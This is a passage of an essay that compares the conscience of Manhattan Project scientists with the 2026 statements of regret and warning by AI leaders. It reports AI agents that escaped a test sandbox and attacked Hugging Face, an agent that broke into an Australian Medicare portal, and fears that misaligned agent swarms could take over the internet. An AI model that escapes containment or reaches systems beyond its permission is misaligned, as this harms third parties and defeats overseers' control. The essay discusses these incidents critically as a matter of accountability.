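| **Joseph Rotblat** | 1944, before use | His superiors; the public only in 1985 | Spying accusation; shut out of the US until 1964 | Yes |
| **James Franck's group** | June 1945, before use | Secretary of War, in secret | Little | No |
| **Leo Szilard** | 1945, before use | The President, in secret | Groves's hostility | Not before the war ended |
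| **Edward Teller** | None; he refused to protest | Szilard, in a letter | None at the time | No |
| **Norris Bradbury** | Possibly 1944 | Unclear | None known | No |
| **Hans Bethe** | By 1950, to the hydrogen bomb | The public | Little | Not at that point |
| **Andrei Sakharov** | Late 1950s, to nuclear tests | Soviet leaders, then the world | His career, then exile | When the government removed him in 1968 |

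### Objecting before Hiroshima

James Franck's group in Chicago finished its report eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, while it could still be prevented. The group opposed a surprise attack on Japan, mainly because it would make international control of nuclear weapons harder to achieve, and wanted the United States to talk to the Soviet Union before using the bomb. Nakazawa stresses that demonstrating the bomb was only one of the alternatives the group suggested.

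They addressed the report to Stimson, but according to Nakazawa he never read it, and it went to Oppenheimer's panel instead. She criticises Oppenheimer for reducing it to a proposal for a technical demonstration, and suspects that he deliberately kept it from circulating. This seems too harsh, because the panel did tell Stimson that scientists who wanted a demonstration feared that using the bomb would damage America's position in later negotiations. That was Franck's main argument, though Oppenheimer and his colleagues gave it only half a sentence.

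Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who helped draft the Franck Report, had more reason than most to feel responsible, because he was behind the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt that started the American effort. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated 3 July, he explained that the scientists had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the country might only be able to respond with atomic bombs of its own. He thought Germany's defeat had removed that reason for building the bomb. He called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" (quoted on the website Portside) and asked President Truman not to use them in that phase of the war.

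Szilard told colleagues in a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He left out arguments about expediency because they would have needed a thorough analysis of the postwar world.

The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was less absolute. Szilard and 69 co-signers from the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Their request was close in spirit to the clearer warning that Oppenheimer said in 1960 he would have wanted.

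General Groves stopped the petition, according to Mitchell's *On July 4, 1945* (2025). He had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to deal with Szilard. In November 1946 he urged David Lilienthal to consider removing people of doubtful loyalty from atomic work. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, guesses that Szilard was one of the people Groves meant.

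Nakazawa doubts that Szilard expected to change the decision, and thinks he wanted to make a scientist's responsibility clear. Szilard ended his covering letter, reproduced in *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, by writing that anyone who wished to "go on record" should have the chance, which supports her view. A recorded dissent has value even if it fails, because nobody can later claim that all the scientists agreed. But the letter was stamped declassified in November 1961, so it did little to inform the public before then. Neither Szilard nor Franck's group resigned over the issue.

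### Teller's reasons for doing nothing

Szilard wanted Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, to circulate the petition at Los Alamos. Nakazawa says Oppenheimer stopped this, but in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) gave his own reasons for not circulating it.

Teller began with a confession as grave as anything Oppenheimer said. He had "no hope of clearing my conscience", and thought that no amount of protesting would save the scientists' souls. He also admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not out of duty. He felt guilt, or at least wrote as if he did, but he denied that building the bomb gave him a say in how to use it.

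His argument went roughly like this:

1. It was an accident that these particular scientists had worked out how to make the bomb.
2. That accident should not give them a voice in how it was used. The responsibility belonged to the people as a whole.
3. The people could take it on only if they knew the facts, so a scientist's proper cause was to get the secrecy lifted.
4. No agreement would keep a decisive weapon out of a real conflict, so the only hope was to get rid of war.
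5. Using the bomb in combat might help, by convincing everybody that the next war would be fatal.

The first three steps make a strong argument. Nobody had elected the physicists, and knowing how to compress plutonium does not make someone a good judge of when to attack a city. Any special right to be heard that came from building the bomb belonged equally to the physicists who supported it and those who opposed it. Remorse can also lead scientists to claim power, because they feel responsible for a weapon and so expect to influence what the government does with it. Oppenheimer came to think that the physicists' sin was believing they knew what was good for man.

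Teller's argument for staying was conditional. He wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid, though he hardly thought he should start protesting. This standard is stricter than that of Szilard, who protested but stayed.

In July 1945 the public did not know the bomb existed. Teller expected the secrecy to end when the military situation allowed, which in practice meant after the attack. Until then, his rule left the decision to a few officials, and the President seems to have misunderstood what the target was.

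Szilard also wanted only to advise Truman. An electrician who finds dangerous wiring in a house ought to tell the family, even though he has no right to decide whether they move out. Scientists who knew what the bomb would do to a city could have had a similar duty without any authority over its use.

Steps 4 and 5 are weaker. Teller gave an opinion about how to use the bomb after denying that he should have a say. He also had little evidence that people who saw a destroyed city would give up war, although many at Los Alamos shared that hope.

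Teller didn't keep to his own rule for long. He returned to Los Alamos in 1949 to work on the hydrogen bomb, fell out with its director over how much authority he had, and left in 1951 to help found a second weapons laboratory. Because what a country builds largely determines what it can use, he could not easily have defended himself by saying that he was helping to decide what to build, not how to use it. Wellerstein notes in *Martian Perspectives* (2012) that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. That claim is hard to reconcile with the letter. His inconsistency does not refute his argument, but if he still believed it, he had no need to change his account of what he had done.

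### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, quit the bomb project, as Teller said he would do himself if convinced. Rotblat had begun work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939, soon after Germany invaded Poland, because he thought only the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using one. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he recalled asking his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, in August 1939 whether he should work on it. Wertenstein would not advise him, but said he would not do such work himself.

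Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, describes a dinner that March at which General Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. In the 1989 interview, Rotblat remembered a less shocking remark, in which Groves called this one purpose of the project. Either way, Rotblat stayed for another eight months, so the remark cannot have been what finally made him leave.

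By Rotblat's account, the decisive news came in October, when James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb. Martin Sherwin, the historian interviewing Rotblat, thought October was too early, but Rotblat was certain of the date. The date is plausible, since the Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported that British atomic scientists had learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get the bomb.

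When Rotblat asked to leave, he found that security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could prove that much of it was invented, because agents had recorded conversations on dates when he was elsewhere. They let him go on condition that he told nobody why. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York. According to the Nuclear Museum, the United States barred him until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

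He wrote that scientific curiosity was the reason colleagues most often gave for staying. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they argued about using it. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some agreed that the work should stop but were afraid for their careers. But he thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

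Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, as summarised by Wellerstein, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out of the project. Rotblat had refused British citizenship, and Groves did not want foreigners taking what they knew home after the war. French scientists on the project were already causing a quarrel between the British and American governments, so it suited Chadwick to remove people who were not British. Rotblat himself warned in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he was omitting personal matters of some importance.

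Both accounts could be true. Wellerstein dates the French quarrel to December, so if Rotblat's own dates are right, he had already decided to leave when it reached its peak. Chadwick may have found the request convenient. Brown also points out that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme.

Joseph Rotblat moved his research into medicine and organised a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

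Rotblat wrote that if a similar situation arose, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way." He told his full story only after forty years, when Holdren, then on the *Bulletin*'s editorial board, pressed him to write the article.

### The man who begged not to come

In 1960 Oppenheimer told Robert Cahn that only one man had begged "on grounds of principle" not to come to Los Alamos. He said the man had to come anyway because he was in uniform, and had been the director ever since. Oppenheimer did not name him, but only Norris Bradbury fits the description. Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, arrived in the summer of 1944, succeeded Oppenheimer the next year and ran the laboratory until 1970.

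Bradbury mentioned no principle when he told the story himself. In the Nuclear Museum's *Norris Bradbury's Interview* (1985), he said he had been happy at the navy's proving ground in Virginia, had two children and a third on the way, and suspected he would never get away from Los Alamos. "I guess I have never regretted it," he added. "We had fun." According to *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* (Bartman, 2024), Bradbury's old superior asked him to come but did not order him to, and Bradbury decided that a man in uniform should not argue about where he was sent. After the Trinity test, he was "just damned pleased that it went off".

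He may have raised a moral objection in 1944 and chosen not to mention it forty years later. More probably, Oppenheimer remembered the man's ordinary reluctance as a moral objection.

If Oppenheimer was right, Bradbury's scruples made no difference to what he did. He agreed to be director for six months and stayed for 25 years, during which the laboratory developed the first hydrogen bombs. He thought the Bikini tests were a waste of time because a ship hit by an atomic bomb would sink, as Oppenheimer told Truman. But he welcomed them because they gave his staff something to work on. In a 1986 interview, summarised in Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he described the hydrogen bomb as more or less inevitable, since nobody could expect every country to agree not to build one.

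### Bethe and Sakharov

Hans Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it. His article *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) appeared in the *Bulletin* in April 1950, three months after Truman ordered the work to continue. Bethe joined the work after the Korean War began, hoping at first to find that such a weapon was impossible. It was possible, and he played an important part in developing it.

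After that he did much to limit nuclear weapons. As a presidential adviser he helped persuade the United States to ban tests in the atmosphere, and he later opposed missile defences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*.

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe wrote an open letter asking scientists in all countries to stop developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. He argued in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that individuals could influence disarmament "by withholding their skills". But he told the *Monitor* that the United States should still keep about 50 bombs, instead of 20,000, because of countries such as Iraq and North Korea.

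He sacrificed very little by making the appeal, since he was 89 and had no weapons work left to give up. In the early 1950s, when withholding his skills would have mattered much more, he had not done so. He was therefore an awkward person to give the advice, but it may still be right, and he knew better than most how easily a scientist with doubts can go along. The Federation of American Scientists (1995), which was not neutral because it had helped to present the letter, reported that many people at that year's Pugwash conference welcomed it and that one called it a "breath of fresh air". It is not known how many weapon designers stopped work because of the letter.

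Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, faced far harsher consequences. He thought at the time that his country needed the bomb to balance American power. In his memoirs he describes a banquet after the successful test of 1955, where he proposed a toast that their bombs should always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge answered with a crude joke implying that scientists should make the weapon and leave others to aim it. The reply shook Sakharov. Truman and Teller had proposed much the same division of labour.

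In the late 1950s Sakharov began to worry about the people that fallout from nuclear tests would kill. In 1961 he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to politicians. Sakharov kept working on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. He was still a weapons scientist in 1968, when his essay on peace and intellectual freedom came out abroad and the government barred him from secret work. He became the country's best-known dissident, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and spent almost seven years in internal exile in Gorky.

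Sakharov never fully disowned his early work on the bomb. Like Oppenheimer, he stopped working on weapons only when his government barred him, but he had published his 1968 essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom knowing he might be punished for it.

### Speaking and stopping

Neither Rotblat's departure nor Szilard's appeals for restraint had much effect on the bomb. Los Alamos had about 3,000 employees at its height, so Rotblat could have delayed the work only if others had followed him, and the security officers' condition kept his colleagues from learning why he had left. Szilard and the other Chicago scientists did explain their objections, but Szilard kept working, and officials could ignore the group without losing anyone they needed. Groves would have found it much harder to ignore a few dozen of the people working on implosion if they had told him in the spring of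 1945 that they would stop unless Japan received a clear warning, but nobody seems to have tried this.

People listened to Bethe and Sakharov partly because they had built the bombs they warned about. A scientist with doubts could take this as a reason to build now and object later, when his objections would carry more weight. Rotblat is the best counterexample, because he gained the standing of someone who had worked at Los Alamos without staying to finish the bomb.

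## What AI leaders have said about their own responsibility

Leaders of AI companies have apologised for particular failures, and their apologies tend to be more definite when they concern smaller matters. They have also warned of much larger dangers, but hardly any of them has said that building the technology was wrong.

People often mistake these statements for confessions. Someone who says "this may be dangerous" is giving a warning, not admitting wrongdoing. An AI leader can give such warnings for years without expressing regret or remorse, or apologising.

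Most of the people in the table worked for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, or for Anthropic, which makes a rival system called Claude.

| Speaker | Date and audience | What they regretted or admitted | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | May 2023, *New York Times* | Part of him regretted his life's work | Left Google, aged 75 |
| **Yoshua Bengio** | May 2023, BBC | Not putting safety first sooner | Little |
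| **William Saunders** | 2024, readers of his blog | No particular wrong of his own | His job; he also risked his shares |
| **Sam Altman** | April 2026, the people of Tumbler Ridge | Not telling police about a ChatGPT user | Legal risk |
| **Alex Turner** | July 2026, readers of his blog | That he could not stay at Google "in good conscience" | His job |
| **Jakub Pachocki** | September 2026, OpenAI's website | No wrong; AI labs were not ready to keep up full speed for much longer | None known |
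| **Evan Hubinger** | September 2026, X | No wrong; Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence | None known |
| **Jacob Coxon** | September 2026, X | Mainly his employers' conduct | His job and his Anthropic shares |
| **Jason Kwon** | October 2026, an Australian parliamentary inquiry | OpenAI's handling of a break-in by its agents | Little personally |
| **Dario Amodei** | September and November 2026, his website | Unnamed "mistakes" | None known |

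### Regret for past work

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, came closest to regretting the whole enterprise. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he suggested he did not find it very convincing.

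The newspaper also reported that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about doing whatever is "technically sweet" when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but that he had stopped doing so.

In October 2024, on the day he won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton distinguished guilty regret, over something you did knowing you shouldn't, from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second kind. This resembles Oppenheimer's anguish without regret, but Hinton had less reason for anguish, because Oppenheimer knew he was making a weapon, while Hinton spent most of his career on research that few people thought dangerous. The catastrophe Hinton fears also has not happened, so his feeling is at most a kind of agent-regret in advance.

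Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. Unlike Hinton in 2024, he said he would have acted differently, but only with knowledge he did not have at the time. He has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on safer AI designs.

Hinton and Bengio did not lose much by speaking out, since Hinton was near retirement and Bengio was a university professor. Both could also say sincerely that the speed of progress had surprised them. That excuse is much weaker for people who were already worried about powerful AI when they founded companies to build it.

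### Altman and the Manhattan Project

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared himself with Oppenheimer more openly than most AI leaders have. In a 2019 conversation that the *New York Times* reported in 2023, he likened OpenAI's ambition to the Manhattan Project's and paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. He also pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday.

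Oppenheimer said something like this in 1945, but by 1953 he treated the arms race as a choice. Altman had chosen Oppenheimer's earlier, more comfortable view.

In July 2023 Altman complained on social media that the film *Oppenheimer* had missed its chance to inspire children to become physicists. Two years later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he recalled the scientists watching the Trinity test and said there are moments when researchers look at what they have made and ask, "What have we done?" He left open whether the answer would be good or bad. People can ask that question in awe as easily as in guilt, and Altman did not admit to any wrong in these remarks.

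Altman admitted failures in August 2026, after OpenAI's software agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Qureshi (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*, reports that he acknowledged both major safety missteps and falling behind rivals such as Anthropic. It is odd to confess these together, since falling behind in a dangerous race is not a moral fault. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he also regretted having made the technology seem "scary". That is regret about how he had talked about AI, which is different from regretting his part in building it.

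In October, Sam Altman said that the world would have to accept some "bad things" done with AI, though not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He may be right that the benefits outweigh such harms. But if moral remainders exist, the people who suffer these harms, who have not agreed to accept them, could still have a claim against whoever made them possible.

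### Warnings from people still building

The Hugging Face attack also prompted warnings from senior researchers. On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw early evidence that they could train models to reason. He recalls that they stayed at the office, absorbing the fact that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and "wondering how to alert people" (Pachocki, 2026). His memory is a little like Oppenheimer's of the morning after Trinity, but Oppenheimer remembered thinking that he had already done harm.

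Pachocki's strongest warning was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The phrase "for much longer" implies that the labs had behaved responsibly up to then. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Altman reposted the essay and called it "an important post", according to *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* in The Indian Express.

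Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

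Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, described statements like Hubinger's and Pachocki's as "unforced confessions of guilt". In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) headed one part "Mea Culpa Cascade". Neither label quite fits, because Hubinger did not say that he or Anthropic had done wrong, and Pachocki did not say that OpenAI had when he warned about speed.

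However, Hubinger supplied most of what a critic would need to accuse him. If an engineer told passengers that their plane had a one in ten chance of crashing and that nobody yet knew how to fix it, they would ask why he was still letting people board. His best answer would be that the plane would take off anyway with a less careful crew, but he would then have to show that his presence made it safer.

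Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer answer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet. He refused to treat the attack as one company's failure and said that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

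That was a fairly specific admission. Amodei partly blamed these incidents on "imperfect filtering" (translated back from Spanish) of faulty training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But he gave this explanation to support a proposal for the whole industry, rather than to apologise to anyone. He also denied that AI companies should have slowed down earlier, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

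Amodei's essay repeated most of Coxon's diagnosis but, as Infobae notes, did not name him. *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), quotes Amodei as saying more directly, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had left and Amodei had not, so they disagreed about what someone with these beliefs should do.

In November, Amodei (2026) came closer to discussing his own responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all, which he had faced years before Anthropic existed. He wrote that the company tries to set a good example that other companies have to match, and that this works better when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also wrote that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but that its record "validates the overall strategy".

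Amodei's remark about acceleration is the more important of these admissions, because it concerns a harm that follows from the strategy itself. The "many mistakes" are too vague to hold anyone accountable for, and he heavily qualified that admission in the same sentence. He also weakened his own case for leading by conceding in a footnote that setting an example works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz uses this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that its best safety practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, the strategy gains too little safety to justify the acceleration it causes.

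Other leaders also gave warnings that month. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that could improve itself without limits, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Altman told a conference that fully autonomous AI development was not currently safe, as Mint's *'Heroes Have Flaws'* reports. Both warnings were about the future, and neither man said he had contributed to the danger.

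### Apologies after real incidents

Altman's clearest apology was about a mass shooting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home and six people at a school, according to police. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over signs of violent activity. The company considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold.

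In April, Altman wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was deeply sorry that "we did not alert law enforcement to the account that was banned in June" (Mint, *Altman apologizes after OpenAI failed to alert police before Tumbler Ridge killings*). He had already spoken to the mayor and the province's premier, David Eby, and they had agreed that he should apologise publicly, but only after the community had had time to grieve.

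Altman's apology was better by Nick Smith's standards than anything Oppenheimer said in public. Altman named a specific failure and addressed the people who had suffered from it. He was less clear about whether OpenAI had made the wrong decision or a reasonable one that ended terribly. The families might care a good deal about the difference, since only the first is an admission of fault. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

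Despite the apology, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California in September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). Altman must have known in April that lawyers might quote his letter in a lawsuit. The apology therefore carried some risk, which is modest evidence that he meant it, although silence after eight deaths would have hurt him too.

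OpenAI apologised again on 6 October, this time to Australia. On 18 June one of its agents had got into a government portal and read unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry. "I want to begin with an apology," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He called the company's response "not good enough" and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, said the breach itself "should not have happened".

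Kwon was most specific about the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical people. He agreed with a questioner that the company should have gone straight to ministers. He was more defensive about the breach itself, calling it accidental and "not super-sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also suggested Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. This may be sound advice, but it doesn't belong in an apology, because it puts some of the burden on the injured party.

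Altman declined to appear. Kwon was senior enough to apologise for OpenAI, but not for Altman's own decisions. The reports of the hearing do not show him apologising for building agents that could break into government websites.

### Resignation statements

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams. In an essay published after he left, he writes that he sometimes dreamed about being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and in his nightmare he learns of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with growing horror, "knowing that I had some small share of the responsibility".

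He would like to think he would have resigned like Joseph Rotblat or signed Leo Szilard's petition, but he admits he doesn't know. That admission is wise, since very few people at Los Alamos did what Rotblat did. He may be too quick to call his share of the responsibility small, since responsibility does not simply divide among everyone who took part.

Saunders uses the guilt he imagines to guide what he does beforehand. He worked out eight principles, such as having a plan for leaving a race and noticing when you can no longer live up to your own rules. When that happens, he thinks the safest course is usually to leave. At OpenAI, he was disturbed that a draft safety policy did not say whether the company would release a system it knew could endanger humanity. He and others objected, and he credits OpenAI with adding a commitment not to release such a system. He still came to distrust its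 leaders and resigned.

He had meant to leave quietly. Then he received an agreement under which departing staff could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI. The company has since taken steps to undo these terms, but he risked a lot by speaking. Even so, he criticises the company's decisions far more than any work of his own.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind for a narrower reason. Google had signed a Pentagon contract that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent managers a 25-page alternative. In July 2026 he wrote that he couldn't stay "in good conscience". Google says it still opposes both uses, though Turner replies that nothing binds it to that position. He objected to a wrong he would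 have taken part in by staying, and did not say that his earlier safety research had been a mistake.

Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

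Coxon faulted many people at OpenAI for not grasping how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did grasp it, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. This is close to the sin of pride that Oppenheimer came to see in himself and his colleagues.

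Oppenheimer included himself, though, while Coxon mostly wrote about "they". Coxon had helped to make these models more capable, but his posts are an accusation and an appeal to other researchers rather than a confession.

Coxon came nearer to confessing at Stanford in November, when the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," he answered, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He said he would give the money away if he thought it would change anything. He also agreed when Reich called one of his replies a dodge.

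Coxon's phrase "blood money" is harsher than any the chief executives have used about themselves, and it implies that he profited from something wrong. But remorse normally includes some wish to give up what one gained by the wrong. In *Hamlet*, the king who has murdered his brother tries to pray but can't repent, because he still has the crown and the queen he killed for. Coxon's argument that a donation would change nothing is also weak, since the money could pay for safety research.

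He gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested. He now says he is not sure he was right to leave, and that he might have done more good by staying to work on safety. He has not ruled out going back. These doubts make him easier to believe than someone who was certain throughout, and they do not show that he was insincere in September.

### Leaders who see nothing to feel guilty about

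Some prominent figures think this anguish rests on a mistake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that nobody yet had the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a cat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2017 that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

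Their position is coherent, because if the danger is imaginary, the builders have no reason to feel guilty about it. They also avoid Hubinger's awkward task of explaining why he works on something he thinks might kill people.

But sincere disbelief excuses someone only if he has looked at the evidence with reasonable care. A ferry owner who never inspects his boat may honestly believe it is safe, but he is still to blame if it sinks. LeCun had thought hard about the question, so this criticism does not obviously apply to him. His remark about cats is harder to defend now, although he could still say that today's systems lack the kind of understanding he meant. Zuckerberg made his remark five years before ChatGPT, and by November 2026 Wang, at Zuckerberg's own company, was warning about loss of control.

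Turner dismisses this kind of disagreement among celebrities. He mentions Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Turner is right that being famous doesn't mean someone knows what he is talking about, but that applies to Hinton too.

Rejecting guilt about a future catastrophe also does not address responsibility for smaller harms. OpenAI's agents broke into a Medicare portal, and someone had to answer for that regardless of LeCun's views on human extinction.

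### Whether the warnings are promotion

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, a suspicion similar to von Neumann's jibe about professing guilt to claim credit. When Amodei published another long essay on AI's risks in January 2026, Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic.

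Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raises the same difficulty about Elon Musk's company, xAI. The company had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, and Musk's whole response to Amodei's September essay was "Dario is right."

Another version of the charge is that the leaders want regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The evidence for this is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, is OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting rules that, under this theory, it should want. His example supports a simpler complaint, that the company did not act in line with the warnings. In September, Altman was "confident"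 that the industry could police itself, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026).

Amodei's defenders reply that he is sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha says she thinks he feels obliged to describe what he sees coming, and does not believe he is protecting his market position. She bases this mostly on how fairly he treats opposing arguments, which is weak evidence because a skilled advocate would treat them fairly too.

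Coxon gives a better reply. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he claimed that executives use milder words with the press than he heard from them in private. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* gives the passage in full. Coxon was leaving, had nothing to sell and lost money by going. He still owned OpenAI shares, but accusing the company of gambling with everyone's lives was unlikely to raise their price.

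However, Coxon said at Stanford that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving. He thinks the fear is real but some of the public talk about slowing down is insincere, and both could be true of the same executive.

The share sale is weak evidence about sincerity. Anthropic filled 94 of the 335 pages of its prospectus with warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV's interview with Turner. Companies list risks in such documents partly so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. Asianet Newsable reports that the shares rose 17% in one day soon after the sale, so the warnings evidently did not deter many buyers, but this does not show that they attracted any.

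Even if the warnings are sincere, they do not excuse the people who give them. An executive who exaggerates the danger to sell a product is misleading the public, but one who believes his own warning is knowingly helping to build something he thinks could kill a great many people, and he needs a very good reason to do so. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that people can make it safely. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could be made safely, "we would stop".

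## What comparable remorse from AI leaders would require

If AI leaders feel something like Oppenheimer's remorse, they should be willing to say which decisions were theirs, accept the consequences, and let outsiders check or stop the work. In 2026 the leading companies did part of this by pausing some training and letting in outside evaluators, but they mostly kept control over how long the pauses lasted and what the evaluators could see.

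### How building AI differs from building the bomb

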